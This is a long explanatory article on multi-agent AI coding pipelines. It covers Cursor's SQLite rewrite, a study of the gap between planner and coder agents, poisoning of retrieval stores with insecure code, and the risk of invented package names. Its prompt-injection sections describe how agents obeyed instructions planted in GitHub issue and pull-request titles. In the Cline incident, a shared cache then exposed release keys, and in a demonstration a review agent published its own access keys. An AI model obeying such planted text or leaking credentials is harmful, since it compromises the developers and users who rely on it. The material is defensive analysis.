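The hidden suite is strong evidence that the new engines return correct answers to ordinary queries, but it is evidence of little else. According to SQLite, the suite doesn't test speed, transactions (groups of changes that a database must complete in full or not at all), or what happens when several users write at once. The guidance for writing its tests also recommends common data types and small, simple values.

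SQLite's developers use this suite as one of four main test systems. They report that it runs 7.2 million queries and compares the answers with those of four other databases. A second system tests both outcomes of every branch in the core code, and a third feeds the engine damaged database files and malicious queries, about a billion variations a day. The developers also simulate power failures during a write, then check that each transaction either finished or left the database unchanged. A database can correctly answer every query Cursor used for grading and still lose data in a power failure.

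Vagabond Research's *20K LOC/Day Won’t Save You. They’ll Just Stack Plausibility* examines a different Rust rewrite of SQLite, also written by language models. The project advertised that its writes were 3.9 times faster than SQLite's, but on a standard benchmark it was about 1,000 times slower. The project's own benchmark had given each thread a separate table, so it never tested several threads writing to the same data.

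Cursor's Opus hybrid passed every query with 4,645 lines of engine code, while SQLite has about 155,800 lines of C. The count may leave out a great deal, since Lin doesn't define engine code, or the swarm may have built much less than the manual describes. Outsiders can't check, because the code that Cursor published comes from a different run, which used only Opus. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an independent commentary, puts that codebase at about 200,000 lines and finds that it lacks a command-line tool, an interface for programs written in C and the file locks that let separate programs share a database safely, all of which SQLite's documentation covers. Lin says the published code looks great at first glance but that Cursor has not analysed it in depth.

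### A cheap coder and a finished specification

Cursor was testing its own harness, and mostly its own models. It makes Composer, and Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". The Decoder notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company. Of the four graded mixes, only GPT-5.5 used none of these models, and it cost the most. The figures may still be right, but an outside team would need to repeat the runs before the ranking deserves much weight.

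Composer is also cheap, but it isn't a small model. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and The Decoder says its benchmark results are level with those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a nine-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, which may not be able to follow the same instructions. Composer also ran as a hosted service, so the result doesn't help a team that divides the work to keep its code private.

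The specification was the most favourable part of the experiment. People wrote the manual over many years to describe software that already worked, so the hard decisions had been made before the first planner started. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, another independent commentary, makes a similar point about the tests, observing that most real work has no oracle as good as these. Under these conditions, the experiment showed that planners can break a complete specification into thousands of tasks and that the coders' work will still fit together well enough to answer the queries. The swarm didn't have to work out from a short request what a user wanted.

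Cursor's browser project came closer to that situation. The agents followed their instructions, but the instructions were flawed in several ways and Cursor's staff had to change them. Lin recalls that a vague order to implement the web's written standards led agents to spend a lot of time on features that few sites use. Nobody had told them that pages should load at a reasonable speed, so they neglected speed until Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits. The first version also settled on an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin calls "a failure of the initial specification".

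## What is lost between the plan and the code: a fuzzing study

In Akita's Rails test, GLM stopped inventing library commands once Opus's prompts named the real ones. In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a planner leaves out something the coder needs. They used a kind of fuzzing, which means testing software with many varied inputs until something breaks. They reworded programming tasks that three multi-agent systems had already solved, without changing the meaning, and looked for wordings that made the systems fail.

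The simplest of the three systems, SCCG (Self-Collaboration Code Generation), has a planner, a coder and a tester. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents. In PairCoder, introduced in *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation via Multi-Plan Exploration* (2024), the planner proposes several plans and picks one. The coder also reports what happened when the code ran, so the planner can drop a plan that isn't working.

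Lyu and colleagues ran each system with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all of which are old models now. In each run, one model filled every role, so when a coder misread a plan, it was misreading text written by the same model.

### Rewording a task until it fails

GPT-4o did the rewording, using one of four operators each time:

- Rephrase: write a sentence in other words.
- Insert: add a sentence at the end, based on what the task already contains.
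- Expand: split one sentence into two.
- Condense: join two sentences into one.

Small changes in wording can introduce errors. PairCoder wrote correct code for "return the n-th Fibonacci number" but got an edge case wrong when the request was "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence."

The researchers read 500 randomly chosen rewordings to check whether the operators had preserved the meaning, and found that they had in 496 (99.2 percent). But the sample came from all the rewordings, and the share with a changed meaning is probably higher among those that caused failures, because a changed meaning can itself make a system fail.

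The search begins with the tasks a system has solved. It picks one, applies a random operator to its wording and runs the system ten times on the result. If all ten programs fail the tests, the task counts as lost and the search stops rewording it. If at least one program passes, the search calculates a reward for the new wording and adds it to the pool if the reward is positive. The search can reword anything in the pool again, so the final version may be several rewordings away from the original.

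The reward adds the drop in the pass rate to the drift of the plan:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\hat{c}_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(p_i,\hat{p}_i)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ on the original wording passed and 0 if it failed, and $p_i$ is the plan from that run. Hats mark the same quantities for the new wording. To measure how similar two plans are, the search uses a language model to turn each plan into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. Plans with the same meaning score close to 1.

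Suppose there are four runs of each wording instead of ten. The original passes all four and the new wording passes three, so the pass rate drops by 0.25. If the four pairs of plans have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, the drift is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.15, and the reward is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40.

The drift term lets the search continue from a rewording that has changed the plan but hasn't yet broken the code. It also makes a positive reward easy to get, because a planner seldom writes exactly the same plan twice, even from identical text. Most rewordings that leave the pass rate unchanged will therefore still return to the pool.

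### How many solved tasks the systems lost

The search made the systems fail on between 7.9 and 83.3 percent of the tasks they had previously solved, depending on the system, the model and the set of tasks. At the low end, PairCoder with GPT-4o went from 315 solved tasks to 290. At the high end, MetaGPT with DeepSeek went from 25 to 4.

The table pools the nine combinations of system and model for each set of tasks. The counts are approximate, calculated from the paper's pass rates and failure counts. A task counts once for each combination that solved it.

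| Tasks | Solved before | Lost | Share lost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short exercises) | 2,626 | 361 | 14% | 8–23% |
| HumanEval (short exercises) | 1,148 | 229 | 20% | 10–42% |
| CodeContest (competition problems) | 351 | 153 | 44% | 16–83% |
| CoderEval (functions from real projects) | 247 | 117 | 47% | 27–76% |
| All | 4,372 | 860 | 20% | 8–83% |

With results pooled in the same way, the systems lost 23 percent of their solved tasks with GPT-3.5 and 17 percent with GPT-4o, so the better model helped only a little. PairCoder usually lost the least, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to its choosing among several plans. It did much worse on CoderEval, which doesn't supply the example tests that PairCoder uses to correct its code.

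The percentages are the share of tasks for which the search found at least one wording that caused a failure. The search keeps trying until it finds one, so a developer who rewords a request once should expect far fewer failures.

Chance may also account for some of the losses. A task counted as solved at the start if any of ten runs passed. Suppose a system solves a task one time in ten, however the task is worded. Ten new runs will all fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Because the search can try again with other wordings, the task will probably soon count as lost even though the wording made no difference. For a task that the system solves half the time, the probability of ten straight failures is only about 0.1 percent. The problem therefore mostly affects hard tasks, and the largest losses were on the harder sets.

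Repeating the original wording just as many times would show how many losses were due to chance, but the paper reports no such control. It also doesn't test a single model working without a planner, so it can't show that dividing the work made the systems more sensitive to wording than one model would have been.

### Correct plans and wrong code

The better evidence about the handoff comes from a manual review of 150 failures. Two developers independently classified them by reading the plans and the code, and their classifications agreed closely. In 113 cases (75.3 percent), the plan's logic was correct but the coder implemented it wrongly, which Lyu and colleagues call the planner-coder gap. In another 23 cases the plan was wrong, and in 14 the original task was ambiguous.

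The 113 cases fall into five patterns:

- Core concepts (37 cases): one task asked for the removal of every element that occurs more than once, so `[1, 2, 2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`. The plan said to "remove all duplicates", and the coder kept one copy of each, which gives `[1, 2, 3]`.
- Conditions (25 cases): a plan said to calculate the product of the numbers' signs and the sum of the numbers. It gave no detail about zero, which needed separate treatment, and the coder left out the check for it.
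- Edge cases (22 cases): a plan told the coder to handle an empty substring but didn't give the expected result, and the coder got it wrong.
- Complex logic (18 cases): the coder couldn't correctly carry out a step such as "sort the coordinates of each row by columns".
- Relational phrases (11 cases): the coder misunderstood expressions of quantity such as "at least as much as".

Some of these plans may not have been correct. "Remove all duplicates" is arguably as much at fault as the code, because it is right only for a reader who already knows which kind of removal the user wants. Both programs fit the sentence, so a reviewer that compared the code with the plan could accept either one.

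This ambiguity may explain why a later study by some of the same researchers seems to reach the opposite result. In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 100 MetaGPT failures and attributed 83 to flawed intermediate outputs, the text that agents produce before the final code. When they corrected that text by hand, 78 of the 83 tasks succeeded. A plan that omits the meaning of "duplicate" could count as correct in the fuzzing study and flawed in *CAM*. The samples also differ, since the fuzzing study used only tasks for which the system had already produced a working plan.

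*CAM* also tested whether models could find the faulty text when given all the intermediate outputs and the incorrect program. GPT-4o did best, agreeing with the human judgement in 41 percent of cases. The models usually failed to locate the cause even though they were told that the code was wrong, which a reviewer in a working pipeline would not know.

### An agent that explains the plan

Lyu and colleagues repaired the systems by changing both the request and the handoff. The repaired system first rewords the request twice and divides its ten attempts among the original and the two rewordings, because the planner or coder may make a mistake with one wording but not with another.

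The second change adds a monitor agent between the planner and the coder, running on the same model as the other agents. Using the request and the plan, it explains the key terms and phrases about quantity, breaks large steps into smaller ones with their conditions, and works through three edge cases. The coder writes the program from this expanded plan. Without running the code, the monitor then compares it with the expanded plan and can send it back once for revision.

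In the substring task, the monitor added examples and detailed instructions for handling an empty substring, and the coder then got it right. The repair fixed 40.0 to 88.9 percent of the failures across the 36 combinations of system, model and task set, and 512 of 860 (about 60 percent) overall. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, each attempt took about a quarter longer.

The researchers then removed parts of the repair to see what each contributed. Explaining the plan helped MetaGPT most, because its plans are abstract. PairCoder's plans were already easier to follow, and it gained more from the extra wordings. The code check alone achieved about 40 percent of the full repair's effect, but removing it from the full repair reduced the effect less than removing either of the other parts. This suggests that the check mostly caught mistakes that a clearer plan would have prevented.

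The headline repair rates are probably too high. Lyu and colleagues assume that no task would succeed without the repair, since every task had just failed ten times. But a system that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten more runs, even without repair. They also say they used separate halves of each dataset for fuzzing and repair, but their counts are inconsistent with this. MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 lost 49 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and its repair results also start from 49 failures. They apparently tested the repair on the same failures that had supplied the five patterns for the monitor's prompt.

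A second test avoids the first of these problems. The researchers reran the whole search on the repaired systems and compared the results with the original ones. On HumanEval, failures fell by 31.2 to 85.7 percent, with the largest drop in PairCoder with GPT-4o, from 14 to 2. This is stronger evidence that the repair works, because both versions faced the same kind of search.

Even so, a repaired system's success depends on the official tests, which identify a working program if any of the ten attempts produced one. A developer with ten programs and no such tests would still have to find the right one.

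The monitor clarifies the plan but cannot reliably fix a plan that is wrong. If a user wants the oldest orders first but the plan says to sort them newest first, a careful explanation makes the wrong instruction easier to follow, and the code check then accepts a program that follows it. A later section covers reviews where the error comes from the specification.

The repair did fix 57.1 percent of the failures due to wrong plans in one setup, SCCG with GPT-3.5, which is probably four cases out of seven. The monitor, which had the original request in its prompt, may have detected a contradiction, or a new wording may have led the planner to a better plan. Seven cases are too few to rely on, and even without a monitor, wrong plans occasionally seem to lead to working code. In *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessed 22 plans that two models had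 written for competition problems. Of the 15 correct plans, 12 led to accepted programs, while none of the 7 incorrect ones did. But when a model judged the plans from all 19 models in the study, a small share of those it marked as wrong still led to accepted programs.

### Does a weaker coder lose more?

The fuzzing study can't answer this, because its planner and coder were always the same model. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) paired strong planners with coders of many sizes. The planner wrote a short numbered plan without code, and the coder received the original task and the plan. For each task, every coder worked from the same three plans, so differences between the coders' scores come from the coders. The table gives some of the pass rates on two sets of Python problems, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner.

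| Coder | LiveCodeBench, no plan | LiveCodeBench, with plan | Code2Bench, no plan | Code2Bench, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9% | 26.1% | 21.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 50.1% | 24.9% | 34.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6% | 56.6% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9% | 68.0% | 34.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 71.1% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 36.9% | 41.2% |

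The plans helped every coder, but weaker coders turned fewer of them into working programs. With the same plans, Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.1 percent on LiveCodeBench and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.1 percent. Model size doesn't fully explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B has about as many parameters as Gemma-3-4B and scored almost twice as high. Qwen3.8-27B also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol working from its own plans, but only by about seven problems out of 175.

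A poor plan can also make a good coding model perform worse. When Qwen3.8-27B worked from plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 58.3 to 50.9 percent. Its prompt included the original task, and it would have done better without the plan.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) also provides some evidence from larger codebases. The study paired one coder, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, with different planners on 500 real GitHub issues. The coder resolved 42.8 percent of the issues with no plan and 48.2 percent with its own plans. Plans from Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to between 54.2 and 56.0 percent, and plans from Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, raised it to 57.8 percent. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may assume reasoning that the small coder can't do, while Sonnet's may spell out more of the steps. That would be another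 example of the planner-coder gap, but the coder resolved only nine more issues with Sonnet's plans than in the better Opus result. The researchers also suggest that Sonnet's style may simply suit Claude Code, the harness they used.

Better plans can't remove the whole loss. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that the agents often had trouble following their plans. Hadhoud and colleagues gave 19 models competition problems with plans written by the problems' setters or testers. The average pass rate rose from 23.2 to 37.7 percent, but even GPT-5, the best of the models, failed 17 percent of the problems.

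None of these studies reworded the tasks, so they don't show whether a small coder is more sensitive to wording. Wang and colleagues' coders had the original task as well as the plan, so they could look up a detail that the plan had left out. A coder that receives only a short step prompt, as in Penny, has to find the detail in the repository or guess.

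## Wrong or hostile text in the retrieval layer

When a plan leaves out a detail, the coder may still find it in the store that the retrieval layer searches. This works if the right passage is in the store, is up to date and comes from someone trustworthy. The coder receives only the text of the passage, so it can seldom check these conditions.

### From a store of files to a few passages

A retrieval layer first cuts files into chunks, since whole files would soon fill the prompt. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) describes a common method, the sliding window, in which each chunk has a fixed number of lines and overlaps the one before. A window can cut a function in half, separating its name and inputs from its body. *cAST* (2025) instead uses the syntax tree, a parser's outline of how the functions and statements in a file nest. It adds neighbouring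 parts to a chunk until another would exceed the size limit.

Better splitting helps a little. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), cAST raised the share of relevant passages among the first five results by 4.3 percentage points on one benchmark, and the share of GitHub issues solved at the first attempt by 2.67 points on another. *MatClaw* (2026) tested an agent on 300 questions about a materials science software library. With 400-token chunks, the agent answered 96.0 percent correctly using fixed windows and 97.0 percent using the best syntax-aware splitter, a difference of three questions.

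The layer then searches the chunks. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, ranks them by how often they contain the query's words, so it suits a query that contains an exact function name. Vector search represents the meanings of the query and the chunks as lists of numbers, as the fuzzing study did with plans, and returns the chunks closest to the query. It can therefore find code that the query describes in other words.

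Some systems add a re-ranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair. The harness puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write the process roughly as follows:

$$E = \text{Rerank}\bigl(q,\ \text{Retrieve}(q, C, K),\ k\bigr), \qquad y = \text{LLM}(q, E)$$

Here $q$ is the request and $C$ is the store. The search returns $K$ candidates, the re-ranker keeps the best $k$ of them as the evidence $E$, and the model writes the code $y$ from the request and the evidence. The search and the re-ranker select passages for relevance, without checking whether they are true, current or safe.

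### Missing and outdated passages

The most common failure is that a needed file never reaches the prompt. Recall is the share of the needed material that the search finds, and precision is the share of what it finds that the task needs. If a change requires four files and the search returns ten, including three of the four, recall is 75 percent and precision is 30 percent. The model can ignore the seven unnecessary files, although they use some tokens and attention, but it can't read the needed file that the search missed.

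Some of the files an agent needs look nothing like the request. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent has one file to edit and must find the others that the edit affects. For example, a developer who asks for a new date format may not mention the billing report that reads the old one. *ContextBench* (2026) points out that agents may also look at relevant code while exploring but fail to keep it in the context they use for the patch.

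How often a search misses depends heavily on the method and the queries. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a 2025 study led from China's National University of Defense Technology, Lin, Chen and colleagues searched about 12,000 functions using descriptions of what each one does. Vector search put the right function in the first ten results for 93 percent of the descriptions, while keyword search did so for 24 percent. Plain descriptions share few words with code, so this was a hard test for keyword search. MatClaw's agent used only keyword search, with three versions of each query, and still answered at least 94 percent of its questions correctly.

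A search can also return an outdated version of the right file. The index is a copy of the project, so it goes out of date when someone changes the code without rebuilding the index. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that splitting the code into better passages doesn't fix this. An outdated passage is harder to notice than a missing one because it answers the question and was once correct.

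### One planted function among 12,000

An attacker can also cause this on purpose. Many retrieval stores draw on public code projects, which anyone may be able to contribute to. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of adding insecure code to such a store, an attack they call knowledge base poisoning.

The researchers started from a public collection of 12,053 real functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with an insecure version and a later, repaired one. The clean store contained only the repaired versions. Each function also had a request describing what it should do, and a model wrote this request if the original code had no suitable comment. Four models then wrote code for each request, with one retrieved function in the prompt as an example.

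In the main attack, the attacker knows or can guess the request and plants the insecure functions that best match it. In another attack, the attacker doesn't know the requests and adds insecure versions of common kinds of code. The table gives the share of generated functions that contained a vulnerability when the models used vector search.

| Model | Clean store | One matched function | Nine matched functions | Unknown requests, store enlarged by 20% |
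|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 32% |

One planted function made up 0.008 percent of the store. According to the paper's summary, a single one can compromise up to 48 percent of the generated code. CodeLlama produced vulnerable code for 29 percent of requests even with the clean store, so planting a function raised the rate by 19 points. The researchers also chose a new function for every request, so the 48 percent combines the results of many functions, and an attacker with many targets would need many functions too.

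The planted function reached the prompt for 38 percent of requests. If it had no effect on the other requests, about 42 to 50 percent of the prompts that contained it led to a vulnerability that would not have occurred with the clean store. Attackers who didn't know the requests had to add more than 9,600 functions to reach a similar share of prompts (35 percent).

Keyword search seemed safer, but it rarely found useful code. It put the planted function into only 5 percent of prompts, and vulnerabilities rose by three to six points. The functions generated with it were much less similar to the correct ones.

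These numbers are rough, because another model judged whether each function was vulnerable. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, the judge was right in 72 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the language. With keyword search, vulnerabilities rose by six points for two models, although only 5 percent of prompts contained planted code, which could therefore explain at most five of those points. A difference of a few points may be noise, but the rises of 16 to 19 points with vector search are too large to dismiss as noise.

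The similarity between the generated code and the correct code hardly changed as the number of planted functions grew. This suggests that the poisoned code still did roughly what was requested, though the researchers did not run the programs. Such code could pass tests of ordinary behaviour, because a login form can accept the right password and reject the wrong one while also letting an attacker read the database.

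The effect does not require an attacker either. The planted functions were real code from before a security fix. A company that copied those projects into its retrieval store before the fix and never updated the copy would have the same insecure functions, and its coding model could imitate them.

Gadey and colleagues later built insecure examples to match particular tasks, whereas the earlier study had selected them from existing code. They added 85 examples to the same kind of store, making up 0.7 percent of the total. Each was among the three passages in the prompt for its task. Code Llama then produced the intended weakness in 79 of 85 tasks, and Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 each produced it in 68. When the store had a safe version of each example instead, Code Llama produced the weakness in 25 tasks.

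The examples also contained comments falsely claiming that the code was secure. Without those comments, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 77 tasks, so it was mostly imitating the code itself. The attack was less effective on 50 unrelated tasks, where planted examples reached the prompt eight times and led to vulnerable code in six.

### When planner, coder and reviewer read the same page

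In both experiments, a single model wrote the code and no reviewer checked it. A reviewer might have caught some of the vulnerabilities, but much less reliably if it searched the same store as the code writer.

Suppose an internal document lists dollars as the unit for a payment function that now takes cents. The planner finds the document and writes "pass the amount in dollars" into the specification. The coder follows the specification and tests the code against a mock payment service that also expects dollars. The reviewer looks up the function, finds the same document and approves the change. All three models have accepted the wrong unit, so a customer who should pay $20 pays 20 cents.

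The agreement adds little evidence, because all three relied on one document. Statisticians would call the document a common cause of the errors. It can produce correlated errors even in models that would otherwise make quite different mistakes. (A later section covers how often models share mistakes without a shared source.)

A bad passage can greatly weaken review if the reviewer has read it too. In an invented example, the passage leads the coder to write five wrong programs. A reviewer that has read the same passage accepts 60 percent of them, or three, while a reviewer with other evidence accepts 20 percent, or one. The example illustrates why giving the first reviewer a different source may help more than adding a second reviewer that uses the same store.

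Having the reviewer write its own query probably won't provide that different source. When Gadey and colleagues reworded all 85 requests, the search still returned all 85 planted examples. Changing the search method can have a larger effect. In the earlier study, vector search put the planted function in 38 percent of prompts, while keyword search put it in 5 percent. But a reviewer using keyword search there would usually have missed the correct function too.

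The reviewer benefits most from direct evidence, such as the current source code of the payment function, the library version the project installs, or the result of running the code. Akita found his own grading mistakes in the Rails benchmark by reading the library's source code.

Independent evidence also has limits. A reviewer that only checks the code against the specification may find the current function and still pass the payment code, because the specification asks for dollars. A reviewer that searches the web for its own evidence reads more text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions for it.

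### Text that gives orders

Poisoned code gives the model a bad example that it may copy. An attacker can also plant text that the model treats as a command, which is called prompt injection. This can work because developers often combine their own instructions with outside text in one prompt, and a model may follow instructions in either part. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and leaves the text somewhere the system will read it, such as a web page or a bug report.

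David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases can solve that problem completely because they can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so it has no such boundary.

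Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an incident of this kind in February 2026. In December 2025, its developers had added a separate, Claude-based agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening a report. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could also run commands on the machine that hosted it.

The harness placed the title of each report directly into the agent's prompt, so a title could contain instructions. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, tested this on a copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time, ran his harmless test code in every attempt. (The next section discusses how readily smaller models obey such text.)

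The sorting agent could read Cline's code and comment on bug reports, but it couldn't change the code and didn't have the keys for publishing it. A separate automated job had those keys, and it built and released a new version every night. Both jobs used the same cache, which kept files between runs to save time. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could put altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the keys.

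Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and published it on February 9 after getting no adequate response. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but someone deleted the wrong key for npm, a site that distributes software packages. On February 17, an unknown person used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines without asking them. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the release contained no malicious code.

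Cline and Khan agree that the attacker could have got the key through a bug report, but nobody has proved that this happened. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies a real report whose title carried planted instructions, and Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

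A single stage can also both read hostile text and have the power to act on it. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes a demonstration by the security researcher Aonan Guan against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which reads proposed code changes. Guan put instructions in the title of a change, and the reviewer then published its own access keys in a comment as findings of the review. In Levi's *GitLost*, a security company reports a similar test in which a public bug report led a GitHub agent to reveal material from the same organisation's private projects.

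### What the defences achieve and cost

One defence is to record where each passage came from. A chunk can already carry its file path and line numbers, and the harness could add the version, the date and who could change the source. The harness could then refuse passages from an old version, or show the reviewer that its evidence and the coder's came from the same file. The record takes little space, but someone has to decide which sources to trust. Neither poisoning study tested this defence, so its effect on vulnerable code is unknown. The defence would be weak against an attacker who contributes to a project that the company already trusts.

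Cline now attaches a signed record to every release, identifying the code and the job that produced it. The record makes an unauthorised release easier to detect, but it would not show that a coder had copied an insecure function, because the record would still be correct.

Other defences try to keep planted text out of the prompt. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) combined keyword and vector search, so an attacker has to fool both. Attacks designed for the combination still succeeded 20 to 44 percent of the time. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious patterns across the whole group of retrieved passages and needs no extra model calls. Another approach has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one bad passage can't decide the result. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) argues that this requires many good passages, each containing enough to answer the question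 alone. Code rarely meets that condition, because a project usually defines a function only once.

CodeGuarder, by Lin and some of the same colleagues, is the one defence for code with measured results in the poisoning research. It finds security advice relevant to the request and adds it to the prompt. Gadey and colleagues tested it against their own attack.

| Coder | Tasks with the weakness, no defence | Tasks with the weakness, CodeGuarder |
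|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 | 51 of 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 | 34 of 85 |

The advice did little to keep the planted code out. In the Code Llama run, 84 of the 85 examples still reached the prompt. The advice also raised the average request from 1,238 to 2,236 tokens and from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. The measured success rates depend on which model judges the answers. The first judge found the weakness in 80 percent of Qwen's undefended answers and 40 percent of the defended ones, while the second found it in 100 and 61 percent. The rate fell by about 40 points with both judges, so the benefit is better established than the remaining risk.

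Separating instructions from data can make prompt injection harder. A harness can put outside text between special markers, and developers can train models to prioritize developer instructions. David C recommends such measures but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He thinks lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword the command. Separation also doesn't protect against poisoned examples, because a coder model is supposed to imitate the code it retrieves, even when the prompt correctly labels that code as data.

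David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what a deceived model can do. He quotes a simple rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who may open a bug report but not publish software should not gain the power to publish because an agent reads the report. Applied to a coding pipeline, the rule might divide permissions like this:

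| Stage | Outside text it may read | What it can do | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Bug reports, documentation | Read the project and write a plan | Publishing keys, permission to change code |
| Coder | Retrieved passages | Edit a temporary copy and run tests there | Passwords, access to live systems |
| Reviewer | The change and its own evidence | Return a verdict | Access keys, permission to merge |
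| Release job | None in a model's prompt | Publish a change that a person approved | A cache that other stages can write to |

Cline's sorting agent had few permissions, and the keys were in another job, but a shared cache undid that separation. Shared notes can do the same in a swarm like Cursor's. If an agent that reads bug reports can write to the notes, and an agent with more permissions later reads them, the attacker's text reaches the second agent as if the first had written it.

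If the harness merges every change that the reviewer accepts, the reviewer's verdict is in effect permission to change the code, and anyone who can persuade the reviewer has that permission too. Requiring a person's approval removes that power, but it takes the person's time and makes the pipeline less automated.

The other drawbacks are mostly inconveniences. Cline no longer uses an AI agent to sort bug reports, and its release jobs no longer use caches, though Khan estimates the caches saved only a few minutes per build. Nobody has measured how many attacks such a division prevents. It helps because an attacker can't steal a key from a model that doesn't have it, however persuasive the text. It doesn't protect against an insecure function in the store, because the coder can copy the function without special permission, and the change then reaches users through the normal release.

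## What a small local coder adds to the risk

A coder can also make dangerous mistakes when nothing in its prompt is wrong, such as naming a software package that doesn't exist. Developers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can register a name that a model invented and put malware under it.

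### Invented package names in 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent such names. They gave 16 models requests for Python code and also gave 14 of them requests for JavaScript. Half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

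It is hard to tell from a program which packages it needs, because Python code imports modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that supplies it. For example, the package PyYAML supplies the module `yaml`. The researchers collected names from explicit install commands, but these appeared in only 7 percent of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then asked the same question about the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of January 10, 2024.

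The models generated 2.23 million package names, including repeats, and 19.7 percent of them didn't exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, made up 5.2 percent of the package names they generated, while the open models made up 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59 percent. The lowest rate among the open models was 13.63 percent, from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters.

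These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024. They also depend heavily on the packages models listed when asked to, which may differ from those they would use in a program.

### Size, training and the 2026 rates

Size doesn't predict how the open models rank against each other, though it seems to explain the gap between open and commercial models. DeepSeek's smallest model did better than its 33-billion-parameter model. Among the general Code Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter version did best, followed by the 34-billion and 7-billion versions.

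Training made a larger difference. Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters on 560,000 answers from the main experiment, after removing those with invented packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.14 to 2.66 percent, below that of GPT-4 Turbo. But it solved only 25.3 percent of HumanEval exercises at the first attempt, down from 51.4 percent. The improvement may also be smaller on requests unlike those in the experiment.

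The comparison also does not isolate the effect of compression. The open models were all quantized, meaning each weight was stored with fewer bits so that the model would fit on cheaper hardware. The researchers considered the effect on accuracy negligible, but they did not test the uncompressed models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the study with the same requests and five newer models. He checked the package names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The table gives the share of names that each model invented.

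| Model | Weights | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
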